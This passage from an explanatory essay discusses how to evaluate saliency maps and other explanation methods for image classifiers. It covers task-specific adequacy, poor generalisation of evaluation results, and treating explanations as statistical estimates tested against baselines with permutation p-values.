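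Most of the evidence therefore comes from the experiment, and the map mainly helps the developer decide what to test. Testing only the 430 networks with a marked tag avoids 57% of the experiments but misses at least 30 of the 100 shortcuts. This is reasonable if experiments are expensive and a missed shortcut does little harm, but not if an unmarked tag leads a hospital to declare a faulty network safe.

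This defence also requires that people form better hypotheses from maps than from the model's errors. Maps may even lead people to consider fewer hypotheses, as they seem to have done in the experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, where they drew attention away from colour and background.

### Adequate for one stated task

Other researchers argue that there is no general answer to whether saliency maps work. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues that anyone who proposes an explanation method should show how it serves at least one purpose. *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024) rejects the idea that there is a single true explanation that every method should approximate. It proposes judging a method by whether it brings a measurable benefit, which may differ for a patient, a radiologist and a developer.

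On this view, a moderate score may be good enough for one job and useless for another. A map that finds compact tags in 80% of the networks that use them could help a developer choose which networks to examine. The same figure would not justify concluding that a network has no shortcuts, because some shortcuts, such as a blur or a change of colour, have no location for the map to mark. As *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out, researchers rarely state which conclusions an explanation allows, so a reader often cannot tell which job a score applies to.

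The drawback of this approach is that evaluation results tend not to hold outside the setting that produced them, according to *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024). Chaszczewicz describes the same pattern for explanations of images, text and graphs, in which a method succeeds in a simple demonstration, later tests cast doubt on it, and further tests give conflicting results about when it works. A hospital that wants to use maps to find tags should therefore plant tags in versions of its own network and measure both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Even then, the rates would apply only to faults that resemble the planted ones.

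### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain areas whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for the chance findings this produces.

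An explanation in this sense is a simplified model that answers questions about the network. Let $q$ be a question, such as how far the output would fall if a patch disappeared. If $a(q)$ is the network's true answer, $S_e(q)$ the answer given by explanation $e$, and $D$ a measure of the difference, the explanation's expected error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\big[D\big(a(q),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

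Researchers should state which questions they average over, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can go wrong, all of which can affect saliency maps:

- **Estimation error:** the result varies with random choices. RISE, for example, produces a slightly different map with each new set of masks.
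- **Misspecification:** no explanation of the permitted kind fits well, as when LIME fits a straight line to a strongly curved function.
- **Non-identifiability:** incompatible explanations fit equally well. If either of two dogs is enough for the label "dog", a map of one explains the label as well as a map of the other.
- **Mismatch:** the method measures something other than what the researcher claims, as when someone presents a slope as proof that the network needs an object.

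More data reduces estimation error, but it does not help distinguish explanations that fit equally well. When several do, the paper recommends reporting all of them or asking further questions to tell them apart. With the two dogs, the tester could cover each dog alone and then both together.

The proposal also calls for tests against alternatives other than guessing. In one experiment, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using the internal activity of BERT, a language model. The classifiers beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. Beating random guessing therefore did not show that BERT had learned anything about sentiment, since layers with random weights preserve some of the information in the words.

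To make such a comparison, a researcher computes a score $T$ for the real network and for $B$ alternative networks. If $k$ of the alternatives score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 20 alternatives the smallest possible value is 0.048, so a small number can be enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

The score and the alternatives need to be chosen carefully for saliency maps. The paper suggests scoring an attribution method by the correlation between the importance it assigns and the actual effects of interventions. But a random network's output also depends on its pixels, so a perfectly faithful method would score 1 on the real network and on every random one. The p-value would then be 1, even though the method was working correctly. To test whether a network has learned to use a tag, it makes more sense to measure how much importance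 the map gives the tag and compare this with maps for networks trained on images without tags. If the maps for four out of 100 such networks gave the tag at least as much importance, the p-value would be $5/101$, or just under 0.05. Unlike a comparison with random weights, this requires training the other networks.

The framework does not apply to studies of what people understand, or to exploratory work that produces hypotheses without testing them. A developer can therefore use a map to come up with hypotheses without calculating a p-value, but needs to test a hypothesis before presenting it as a finding about the network.
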